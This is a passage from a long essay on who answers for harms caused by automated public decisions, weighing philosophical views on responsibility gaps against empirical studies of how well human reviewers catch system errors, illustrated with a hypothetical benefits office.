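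*Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), an earlier article by Kiener, also responds to the charge that the idea is a contradiction in terms. If answering means giving one's reasons, the driver seems to have nothing to say, because he had no reason to hit the child. But he did have reasons for driving as he did, and the parents would want to hear those.

The strength of the reply about earlier opportunities depends on how broadly we describe the harm. The benefits director had plenty of chances to take precautions against "wrongful refusals", but before the first complaint she may have had none to take precautions against "refusals caused by an income rule with no field for back payments". The broader description seems right for her, since her job is to pay families correctly. But if we broaden it further to "harm to claimants", she has to answer for almost anything the office does to a family,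 even though she may have had very little earlier opportunity to prevent it.

Shoemaker could also accept that the driver ought to speak to the parents, but consider this a matter of decency rather than responsibility. The difference matters to the family that lost its benefit because, if Kiener is right, they are entitled to an explanation from the director even when she did nothing wrong. Otherwise they may have to rely on her kindness.

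### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when our moral assessment of a person depends on things she couldn't control. Two lorry drivers may be equally careful, but a child runs in front of only one of them.

Under anticipatory oversight, the principal depends less on the agent happening to act well in each case and more on her agenda happening to cover the cases that come up. Baum and colleagues insist that bad luck doesn't make a reasonable agenda negligent. She still has to answer for the results, but she can avoid blame by explaining what she could and could not have anticipated. They also think accepting some luck is part of taking on any role.

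Luck still affects whether there is any harm to explain. Suppose two directors write the same agenda, and a wrongly refused family loses its home in only one of their districts. That district's director spends months answering questions from a parliamentary committee, while the other never hears about the problem. This is easier to accept if the committee separates answering for a result from being blamed for it, but a director who has to explain an eviction in public will probably feel blamed anyway.

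### Paperwork that only looks like control

An office can produce the many documents a normative agenda involves without being in control of its automated decisions. The benefits office could copy another office's agenda, have a manager sign an inspection form every month and never change anything. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their proposal can't prevent it, though they think it makes the pretence easier to detect. A real agenda contains reasons and exceptions, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The principal must answer for harm even if her paperwork is in order.

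An auditor could also look at the revisions. If twelve monthly inspections led to no changes, either the first agenda was unusually good or nobody was really checking. Real inspections take time, and Baum and colleagues say employers must treat this time as a requirement of the job. The people affected also need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it. For example, a student can't ask the professor to explain an agent's decision to decline her meeting if she doesn't know the agent made it.

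### When there are several principals

Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who oversees one or more agents. They exclude cases in which several people share oversight, agents negotiate with one another, or the principal is an institution. Their account therefore doesn't cover the benefits office, where Parliament sets the income limit, the ministry sets the budget, the director sets the priorities, and the contractor supplies the default settings. It probably doesn't cover most other public bodies either.

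The director would have to write rules she did not choose into the agenda. If a family loses its benefit because of the income limit, she can explain how the office applied the limit but cannot justify where parliament set it. One solution is to divide the agenda, so that each person answers for the part she wrote. This would fit the practice of attaching duties to positions, as in Canada's directive. But the parts may conflict. If the ministry wants to cut spending by a tenth and the director wants to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, somebody has to decide which instruction the system follows, and Baum and colleagues do not work out who.

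## The views that no arrangement can fully secure responsibility, or that none needs to

The views so far all assume that somebody can be responsible for the decisions of a well-run benefits office. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow doubt that anybody can be responsible for the decisions of machines that learn or choose for themselves. Other philosophers think there is no gap in responsibility, or that a gap is sometimes good.

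### Matthias on machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and a user who operates the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

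This division fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, even if engineers can prove that its average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible.

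The argument runs as follows.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and users can't predict or control everything it does.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do.
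4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. The gap will therefore remain unless people change their moral practices and laws.

The argument doesn't apply to the benefits office's income rule. The engineers wrote that rule themselves, and Matthias thinks errors in such programs are always the programmer's, since someone can find and fix them. The argument would apply if the office bought a system that learned from past decisions and kept adjusting itself. But step 4 would then be doubtful, because simple software can compare a family's income with a limit.

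Matthias also considers having an expert check every output. He objects that a machine for diagnosing lung cancer is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if each one came with an expert.

### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks whom we should put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

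1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can normally be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because her orders did not determine the choice.
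4. The weapon is not responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He thinks that killing people when nobody will take responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

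Sparrow expects human approval to solve the problem only temporarily. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can attack the communications link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country removes the supervisor, others will have a strong incentive to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still hold her responsible. The benefits official who reads "income above threshold" is in much the same position.

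Both arguments depend on the premise that designers, operators and commanders lack the control or foresight that blame requires. They plausibly lack control over any particular act of the machine, but they did control whether to use it, and they knew that it would sometimes go wrong. Matthias deals with this only in a footnote, where he says that knowing how 97 per cent of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. Yet people often blame one another for taking risks. A driver who races through a village is to blame for hitting a child, even though she couldn't have known which child it would be.

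Sparrow recognizes this difficulty and agrees that a commander who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because she accepted that risk. He replies that an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses its targets, but he admits that the nature of this choice is "somewhat mysterious". If the weapon's choice is only unpredictability, the commander should be responsible for it, as she is for stray shells. Otherwise, someone has to show that a machine could make a choice of this kind without being responsible itself.

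Sparrow answers that child soldiers are already in this position. Their commanders do not fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible for what they do. The comparison may weaken his argument, because a commander who arms children and sends them into a village seems responsible for the people they kill. His later paper *Robots and respect* concedes that if a robot is only a means people use to kill, the objection from respect depends on conventions about what respect requires. It still concludes that governments should prohibit these weapons.

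### Whether an earlier choice is enough

One could answer Matthias and Sparrow by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver. Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many apparent cases of tracing do not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility, because the person could not have foreseen the outcome when making the earlier choice.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, discuss Vargas's example of Jeff, who at fifteen notices that rude boys seem to attract girls and trains himself to be rude. By middle age, rudeness is part of his character. As a manager, he callously tells long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. He seems responsible for how he treated them. But if he can no longer help being rude, his responsibility has to come from the choice he made at fifteen, when he had no idea that he would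 ever dismiss anyone. Vargas thinks we can give up tracing responsibility back to earlier choices, revise the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat some people badly. They also doubt that he has lost control, since we normally assume that rude people can restrain themselves. The second reply doesn't apply to a designer who left the project years ago and can't change what her system does.

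Suppose that in 2020 an engineer trained a system on five years of the benefits office's decisions. Back payments were rare in those years, and officials sorted them out by telephone, which left no record in the data. In 2026 the tax authority starts making back payments as lump sums, and the system wrongly refuses a family that received one. By then the engineer works for a bank. She could not have foreseen this refusal, but she could have foreseen that claims would change and that a system trained on old decisions would get some new claims wrong. Fischer and Tognazzini would probably hold her responsible if she did nothing about it.

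But she may have done something. Suppose she told the office to retest the system every year, and the office did so on a reasonable sample that happened to miss the problem. She could still have foreseen that the system would make some mistakes, as any system does. If that were enough for blame, we would have to blame every engineer whose system failed. She is to blame only if she also failed to take reasonable care.

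*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) describes Matt King's argument that negligence or recklessness fully explains our judgements about cases such as the drunk driver, so tracing isn't needed. We would then ask only whether the engineer took an unreasonable risk in 2020. This question is easier to answer, and it leaves a smaller gap than Matthias thought there was. But if she and everyone else took only reasonable risks, there is still nobody to blame for the refusal.

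What counts as reasonable care also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes a programmer who released a "worm", a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. It was debatable whether he had been negligent, because worms were new, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Likewise, the engineers of the first benefits system to fail because of back payments may have an excuse that the engineers of the second do not.

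### Many hands and divided understanding

A real system has many designers, which brings back the problem of many hands. Besides the Therac-25, the encyclopedia mentions the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Investigations found design errors, human errors, a lack of training and problems with organisational culture. Many people could have acted differently, so it is hard to say which of them should answer for the crashes.

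It also lets everyone involved blame someone else. Goetze imagines the developers of an autonomous weapon saying that they never intended an immoral killing, and blaming the politicians who approved the purchase, the officers who ordered its use or the soldiers who switched it on. Each of those people could also deny intending the killing and blame the others.

A responsibility gap can open even when some people know the system's limits and nobody means to misuse it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which a weapon's programmers know very well what it can't do but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for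 its use, and each group does only one of these.

Adding people may not help. Suppose the benefits office has the same problem and the director hires a reviewer. The engineers now have one more reason to assume that somebody else will catch mistakes, and the reviewer knows no more about the income rule than the director does. The director then hires a compliance manager, who collects signed forms from the engineers and the reviewer. The manager knows that everyone has signed but not how the software calculates income, and the office still has nobody who meets the tracing condition.

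A new person would close this gap only if she learned how the rule works and where it fails, and accepted that families could hold her responsible for it. The office could also train someone it already employs. Either way, the gap would remain for harms that nobody could have foreseen.

### Porter's argument from delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when a system causes harm, but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. In one of her examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. Its developers worked with physical therapists to make it safe, and it adapts to each resident. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination somehow makes the robot pull too hard, wrenching his shoulders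 and wrists.

Porter uses a distinction from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to separate two questions. The first is to whom we can attribute the injury, as a basis for judging them morally. She attributes it to the people who decided to delegate the lifting to the robot. They include whoever made that decision on the spot, presumably the home's manager, and the people who designed the robot and approved it for this use. Porter treats delegation as an exception to the usual rule that responsibility requires control and knowledge.

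The second question is whether these people are to blame. They are if they were negligent, if they considered only the likelihood and severity of injury and ignored moral values, or if the robot's purpose wasn't good enough to justify the risk. Helping frail people to stand and sparing staff heavy work may well justify a small risk. The benefits director would find the risk harder to justify if her only purpose was to save wages, because the office gets the savings while families bear the risk. On Porter's account, she could be to blame for a refusal that nobody could have foreseen, even if the office had tested the system carefully.

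This is probably the best reply to Matthias, because it concerns a choice that people did control and whether that choice was justified. But Matthias could still ask why delegating a task should connect a person to a harm she could neither foresee nor prevent. And if the purpose was good and everyone took care, Porter can attribute the harm to people but can't blame them. That resembles Kiener's strict answerability, and it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone it would be fair to punish.

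### Tigard on existing practices

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Pessimists, who want to restrict or stop the use of AI, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap, both assume that it does. Tigard thinks that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope.

A defender of this view can point out that people rarely have full control, even without computers. If a hospital loses a patient's test results, the patient may never find out who misplaced them, but she can still demand an explanation, complain about a careless manager and ask the hospital to change its procedures. A family that loses its benefit through an automated decision can do the same. The benefits office would need a complaints desk with enough staff to answer, but it would not need a new theory of responsibility.

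One objection is that these practices often fail. During Robodebt, people could appeal to a tribunal and complain to an ombudsman, but the unlawful scheme ran for more than four years. Tigard could answer that Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so its failures came from weak institutions and dishonest officials. This is a fair answer to Matthias, whose argument is about learning machines, but it is less reassuring to a family that wants to know whether anyone will answer its complaint.

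### Danaher on tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that autonomous machines can create responsibility gaps but argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because something of moral value is lost whichever option a person takes. Danaher describes three ways of coping, each with drawbacks: people may deceive themselves that the choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Danaher thinks handing the choice to a machine has fewer drawbacks than handing it to another person, but only if we accept that nobody may be responsible for the result.

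Suppose the benefits office has an emergency fund of €20,000, and 50 equally desperate families each need €500. The office can pay only 40 of them. An official who has to pick the other ten may be troubled by the choice, even though she had no better option. If software picks them, nobody has to bear that burden. An office that followed Danaher would let people decide which claims are equally urgent, use the software only to choose among those, and not look for someone to blame afterwards.

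The argument doesn't cover the family with the back payment, because that decision had a right answer and the office got it wrong. Managers would also be tempted to excuse ordinary mistakes by calling them tragic choices. The emergency fund was only €5,000 short, so whoever set its budget may have been able to prevent even that tragedy. Danaher claims only that some gaps are welcome, and his argument is most convincing when the shortage is real and nobody in the organisation could have ended it.

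### Hindriks and Veluwenkamp on acceptable risk

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think that harm caused by machines leaves no gap in responsibility. If everyone involved took proper care, the harm was blameless, and having no one to blame is not a defect in our moral practices. If someone did not take proper care, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, we can blame that person indirectly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the debate should focus instead on whether the machine's risks are morally acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, the machine has what they call a "control gap". Its causal control over what happens falls short of guidance control, the reason-responsive kind that people have over their own actions and that the machine should emulate.

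This view takes seriously a point that Matthias left to a footnote. Nobody can predict each mistake a learning system will make, but the benefits office can measure how often it makes them and stop using it if there are too many. The engineer who trained the system would be responsible for the level of risk she accepted, which she could know, but not for a particular refusal six years later.

Kiener would reply that someone can owe the family an explanation even when no one is to blame for the harm. Proper care is also hard to define when a technology is new, as the computer worm case showed. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept both points and still say that reducing the risk should come first, because most families would prefer a correct decision to a good explanation of a wrong one.

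### Prohibition, compensation or a risk standard

Sparrow's argument supports a ban, at least on weapons that really choose whom to kill. It doesn't extend easily to decisions about benefits, because the office can usually repay a family it wrongly refused. It applies better to the decision to take a child away from its parents, since nobody can give them back the lost years. Matthias's reasoning suggests a narrower rule, under which the office could use a trained system but not let it keep learning between tests. Testers would then examine the same system that later decides claims, though they might still fail to test for the right things.

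Someone who accepts that nobody is to blame for certain harms could still want the office to compensate the people affected. Matthias points out that society already does this with faultless accidents, and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 2,000 of its 100,000 claims a year, and each of these families loses €300 a month for three months before the office corrects its mistake. Repaying them would cost €1.8 million a year, or €18 for each claim the office handles. The families should not have to prove that anyone was at fault. But if €18 a claim is less than the office saves on wages, the director may pay it and leave the software as it is, so repeated mistakes should also trigger an investigation.

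On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view, the office should set a risk standard before launch. Since a low overall error rate can hide errors involving back payments, the standard should also apply to each type of income, and somebody has to think of counting back payments as a type. A family wrongly refused within the permitted error rate has still lost its money, so the office would need a way to find and repay such families even when the system meets the standard.

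## Can reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but most experiments suggest that they miss many others, and they sometimes overturn correct results. These errors matter most to people who want a person to decide each case. The other views rely less on the official's judgment, but a manager who sends her unusual payments to review still needs to know how well she judges them.

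### Why people miss mistakes they could have found

Automation bias, or deferring too readily to a system, can take two forms. An official may refuse a family because the system proposed refusal, even though the bank statement shows that the money was a one-off. Or she may pay someone who isn't entitled because the system gave no warning. In both cases she relies on the system's output instead of looking for information herself. She may do so without being lazy, because if the system was right about the last 300 claims, she can reasonably expect checking the next one to be a waste of time.

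Rare errors are also harder to notice. If the system gets one claim in 50 wrong, an official who handles 45 claims a day sees about one wrong proposal a day. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 1,000, she sees one about every 22 working days. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns hospitals against relying on doctors' watchfulness for this kind of checking.

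Anchoring means that the first answer a person sees shifts her own answer towards it. An official who reads "income above threshold" before she opens the file will tend to look for signs of a high income, and a €900 deposit will seem to confirm that the family has one. If she had read the bank statement first, she might have asked why the family received that money only once.

People who rely on a system can also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in fewer patients after they had become used to it than before. The study was observational, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. The AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness would not restore a lost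 skill.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told everyone that the system was 96 per cent accurate, then made it steadily worse. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, a further clue that something was wrong.

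Half the participants saw the system's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the system's. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people notice wrong advice. It also let them measure how well these 24 people did without help.

In the first ten recordings, participants' final answers were right 81 per cent of the time, less often than the system's. By the last ten, their accuracy had fallen to 58 per cent. In the last three blocks, their final answers were right more often than the system's, because they overrode some of its wrong answers, but less often than the unaided answers, whose accuracy stayed roughly the same throughout. There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in the last ten recordings, so participants gave its wrong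 answer 42 per cent of the time, though they would have made some of those mistakes without it.

In the last ten recordings, people who had judged before seeing the system's answer got 52 per cent right, and those who saw its answer first got 65 per cent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and only ten recordings, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it shows that people may still abandon an answer they have committed to.

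Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. As the system got worse and disagreed with them more often, people who judged first lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the system, although their answers were as good as before. Someone who repeatedly hears murmurs in hearts that the system labels normal may conclude that she is bad at hearing murmurs. When the researchers asked afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. The number rose to only 18 when participants were asked directly about changes.

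The trial was artificial in several ways. There was no patient to examine, the system got worse much faster than most real systems would, and the recordings always came in the same order of reliability. Participants also had no queue of patients and could replay each recording as often as they liked, which probably made the task easier than real oversight.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight is successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the system alone when the system was good, and did worse than a person alone when it was bad.

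Earlier research found similar problems. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do well when the people were better at the task than the AI. In the heart-sound trial, however, participants lost accuracy even when they were better than the system, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96 per cent accurate.

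### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the system. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a discriminatory system, and others used one programmed to be fair.

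Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals in their study followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. If each decision was a choice between two options, someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it almost as often by chance. This may explain why the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the same research centre, wrote that the professionals had largely ignored the advice. In a later summary, the Lab (2025) emphasises instead that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Both descriptions mean that the professionals did not correct the discrimination.

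The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove it, because participants' own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Similarly, a benefits official who thinks that self-employed people hide their earnings may overturn wrong refusals for everyone except the self-employed. Giving her more time and authority would not help the people she distrusts, and could make their position worse.

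### Prison staff and RisCanvi, police and VioGén

Experiments last an hour or two, but prisons in Catalonia have used automated advice since 2009. Their system, RisCanvi, estimates, for example, how likely an inmate is to reoffend or break the terms of a temporary release. The estimates inform decisions about leave, transfers and parole. Staff interview the inmate and enter their findings, a formula produces a risk level, and other professionals, called validators, accept or change it.

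The Spanish magazine Telos cites a report in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that staff had contradicted the algorithm in 3.2 per cent of 89,638 uses since 2009, or about 2,900 times. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, gives a compatible figure, saying that the validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95 per cent of cases.

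Spanish police use VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Officials said police accept the scores about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes it to a 2014 study. Some of these sources may therefore be repeating an old number, which makes the figure less certain than the count for RisCanvi.

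In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) blames the low rate of changes partly on heavy workloads and partly on the extra reports officers must write when they disagree with a score. According to audit text in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked.

The scores can be badly wrong. The Star reports that since 2007 at least 247 women have been killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. These deaths show that somebody should check the scores, but they don't show whether a careful officer could have recognised the danger from the information she had at the time.

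### What a low override rate can hide

There are at least three reasons why Spanish officials might rarely change a result, even if they don't simply do whatever the computer tells them.

The first is that reviewers may have little to disagree with. *Informe Tiresias*, an official audit of RisCanvi by the company Dribia, found that most of RisCanvi's ratings were "low" and that most of the events it predicts are rare. Inmates harmed themselves within six months of only 1.6 per cent of assessments, and broke the terms of their sentence after 0.6 per cent. A psychologist who had never seen the algorithm's ratings would probably also write "low" for most inmates, so the two sets of ratings would usually match.

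Staff also provide the information that RisCanvi uses. If a psychologist thinks an inmate is dangerous, this may influence how she records his attitude or behaviour in prison. The algorithm would then give him a higher score because of her opinion.

Martínez Cristóbal notes that officers using VioGén may raise a risk score but never lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and she appears in the statistics as agreeing with it.

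High agreement isn't reassuring either. Martínez Cristóbal reports that, in the same audit, RisCanvi's full assessment missed 72 per cent of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently. Staff rarely changed a rating, so they must have accepted many of these misses, though it's unclear whether they could have predicted the crimes any better.

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 proposals, and their officials overturn 30.

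| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 40 | 200 |
| Proposals overturned | 30 | 30 |
| Overturned proposals that were wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 75 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

Offices A and B both override 3 per cent of the system's proposals. Officials at Office A are excellent at catching its mistakes, while those at Office B miss nearly all of them, and half of their overrides are wrong. To tell the offices apart, someone has to establish independently which proposals were wrong.

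### Evidence that reviewers can succeed

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, where child-welfare screeners see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, the screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

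This finding deserves a lot of weight because the screeners were professionals making real decisions, and the errors came from a real fault rather than a researcher's design. It contradicts the claim that people who work with an algorithm stop thinking. But it concerns one tool in one county, and it doesn't show that the screeners caught every wrong score.

The screeners may have done better than the doctors because they had other information, such as what the caller had told them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions other successes, including drivers who took over when an autonomous car was in danger and users who spotted false statements by ChatGPT. In both examples, people could recognise the mistake without the system's help, because they could see the road or already knew the fact. If this explanation is right, showing a benefits official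 the bank statement would help more than telling her to be careful.

Advice can also improve people's judgement. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants estimated how likely a released prisoner was to return to prison within two years, and could revise the estimate after seeing the algorithm's. The algorithm's support made every group's predictions somewhat more accurate. A group of students and professionals, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, did better than people recruited online. But a person who defers to a mostly reliable algorithm will also become more accurate on average, so the improvement doesn't show that participants could tell when the algorithm was wrong.

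### How well the remedies work

A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious can backfire. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, notes that doctors frequently dismiss correct advice in favour of their first impressions. Reviewers need a way to distinguish good advice from bad.

**Judging first.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To trust or to think* (2021) that cognitive forcing, such as having people decide before they see the AI's answer, can reduce overreliance on AI. It did not do so in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues still think it might help doctors keep their skills. At the benefits office, judging first would take about as much work as having officials decide every claim themselves.

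**Explanations.** In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had practised for several rounds. The experiments Green cited were no more encouraging. A general explanation of the income rule would probably not help the official much, then, but a breakdown such as "wages €1,200, other payment €900" might help, because she could compare it with the bank statement.

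*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In a newsletter account of what appears to be the same trial, Patel says that 44 doctors first took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Patel reports that training did not prevent automation bias. But every doctor was trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

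People learn to judge advice partly by finding out how cases ended. Portela and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which online volunteers predicted reoffending better than COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. The volunteers learned the true outcome after every prediction. In a later experiment without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithm. Benefits officials usually get little feedback, because a family that loses its benefits may never appeal, and the result of a successful appeal may go to another department. Sending officials the results of appeals against their decisions would be cheap, but it would leave out families who never appealed.

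**Planted errors.** The office could put copies of old claims with wrong proposals into an official's queue, and remove them before any letter goes out. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. With one planted claim in every 50, an official would see about one a day, however rare real errors had become. This ought to help her stay vigilant, but she might learn to recognise the planted claims and miss other kinds of mistakes. A more certain benefit is that the office would know what share of the planted errors she catches.

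**A second reviewer.** If two officials each catch a quarter of the mistakes, independently of each other, together they catch about 44 per cent (1 − 0.75²). But officials who see the same screen and proposal will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second may be less careful because a colleague has already checked. A second reviewer is therefore most useful if she can't see the first one's answer and has some information the first one didn't have.

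Schlicker and colleagues also suggest giving part of the job to someone else. Hospitals and developers can use monitoring tools to follow results across thousands of patients, and are better placed than a busy doctor to notice that a system has begun to fail. At the benefits office, an analyst might need only an hour a week to check the refusals for signs of a similar failure.

### A study for one workplace

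The benefits office cannot learn from any of this how well its own officials catch mistakes. In a 2023 policy brief, Walter argues that organisations should use human oversight only where they have shown that it works in their own case. A short test on old files, like the one Green's proposal would require, is a good start. But officials pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and an afternoon is too short to show how they work after months of correct proposals from the system.

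A better study would run during normal work. The office would compare four ways of deciding claims:

1. The system decides alone.
2. Officials decide from the full file, without seeing the system's proposal.
3. Officials see the proposal and approve or overturn it, as they do now.
4. Officials do the same with one change, such as a breakdown of the income.

The office would plant copies of old claims whose correct answers it knows, and attach a wrong proposal to each. Some proposals would be based on a misread back payment, and others on an outdated rule or another person's tax record. Halfway through, the office would suddenly make one type of error common, to see whether anybody reported it. Officials should know that the office is planting claims, but not which ones, and the office should promise not to discipline anyone for missing the errors.

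If officials catch about a quarter of wrong proposals, the office would need about 290 wrong proposals (1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.05²) to estimate that share to within five percentage points, and more if its officials differ a lot from one another. With 300 planted claims in each of the third and fourth groups, and one planted claim in every 50, the officials would handle 30,000 claims. Ten officials who each do 45 a day would need 67 working days, which is long enough for their attention to decline as it would in an ordinary month. The second group's 600 full files would take 300 hours at half an hour each.

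Planted claims contain only the errors somebody thought of. Experienced caseworkers would therefore also have to decide a random sample of ordinary claims, using the full file for each, without seeing what the system or the officials had decided. A sample of 500 would take another 250 hours. It would show how often officials overturn correct proposals, and might reveal an error nobody had expected.

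Suppose the system alone gets 20 claims in 1,000 wrong, officials alone get 35 wrong, and officials who see the system's proposal get 24 wrong. The officials do better with the system than without it, but their review results in four more mistakes per 1,000 claims than the system makes alone, and the office has to pay for their time. The director could let the system decide alone and move the officials to appeals and unusual payments, but she would first have to check which mistakes they add and which they prevent. If they prevent wrongful refusals and add small overpayments, she might reasonably keep them as reviewers. She would also have to repeat the study after a major software update, because officials who are used to the old system's mistakes may not notice the new one's.

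## How much case-by-case work can people give up?

People can probably give up most of the case-by-case work at the benefits office and still control its decisions, if they spend some of the time they save checking how often the system is wrong. A calculation with invented figures shows why.

The system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 4 per cent of them, or 4,000, wrong. The office can pay for about 6,700 hours of review, the work of four officials. If they read every file, they have four minutes for each. Suppose that at this speed they catch 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct decisions. With the same hours they could read 10,000 files for 40 minutes each, catching 80 per cent of the errors in those files and still overturning 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

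| Files the officials read | Errors in those files | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000, for 4 minutes each | 4,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 240 |
| 10,000 flagged files, for 40 minutes each | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 1,520 |
| 10,000 random files, for 40 minutes each | 400 | 320 | 96 | 224 |

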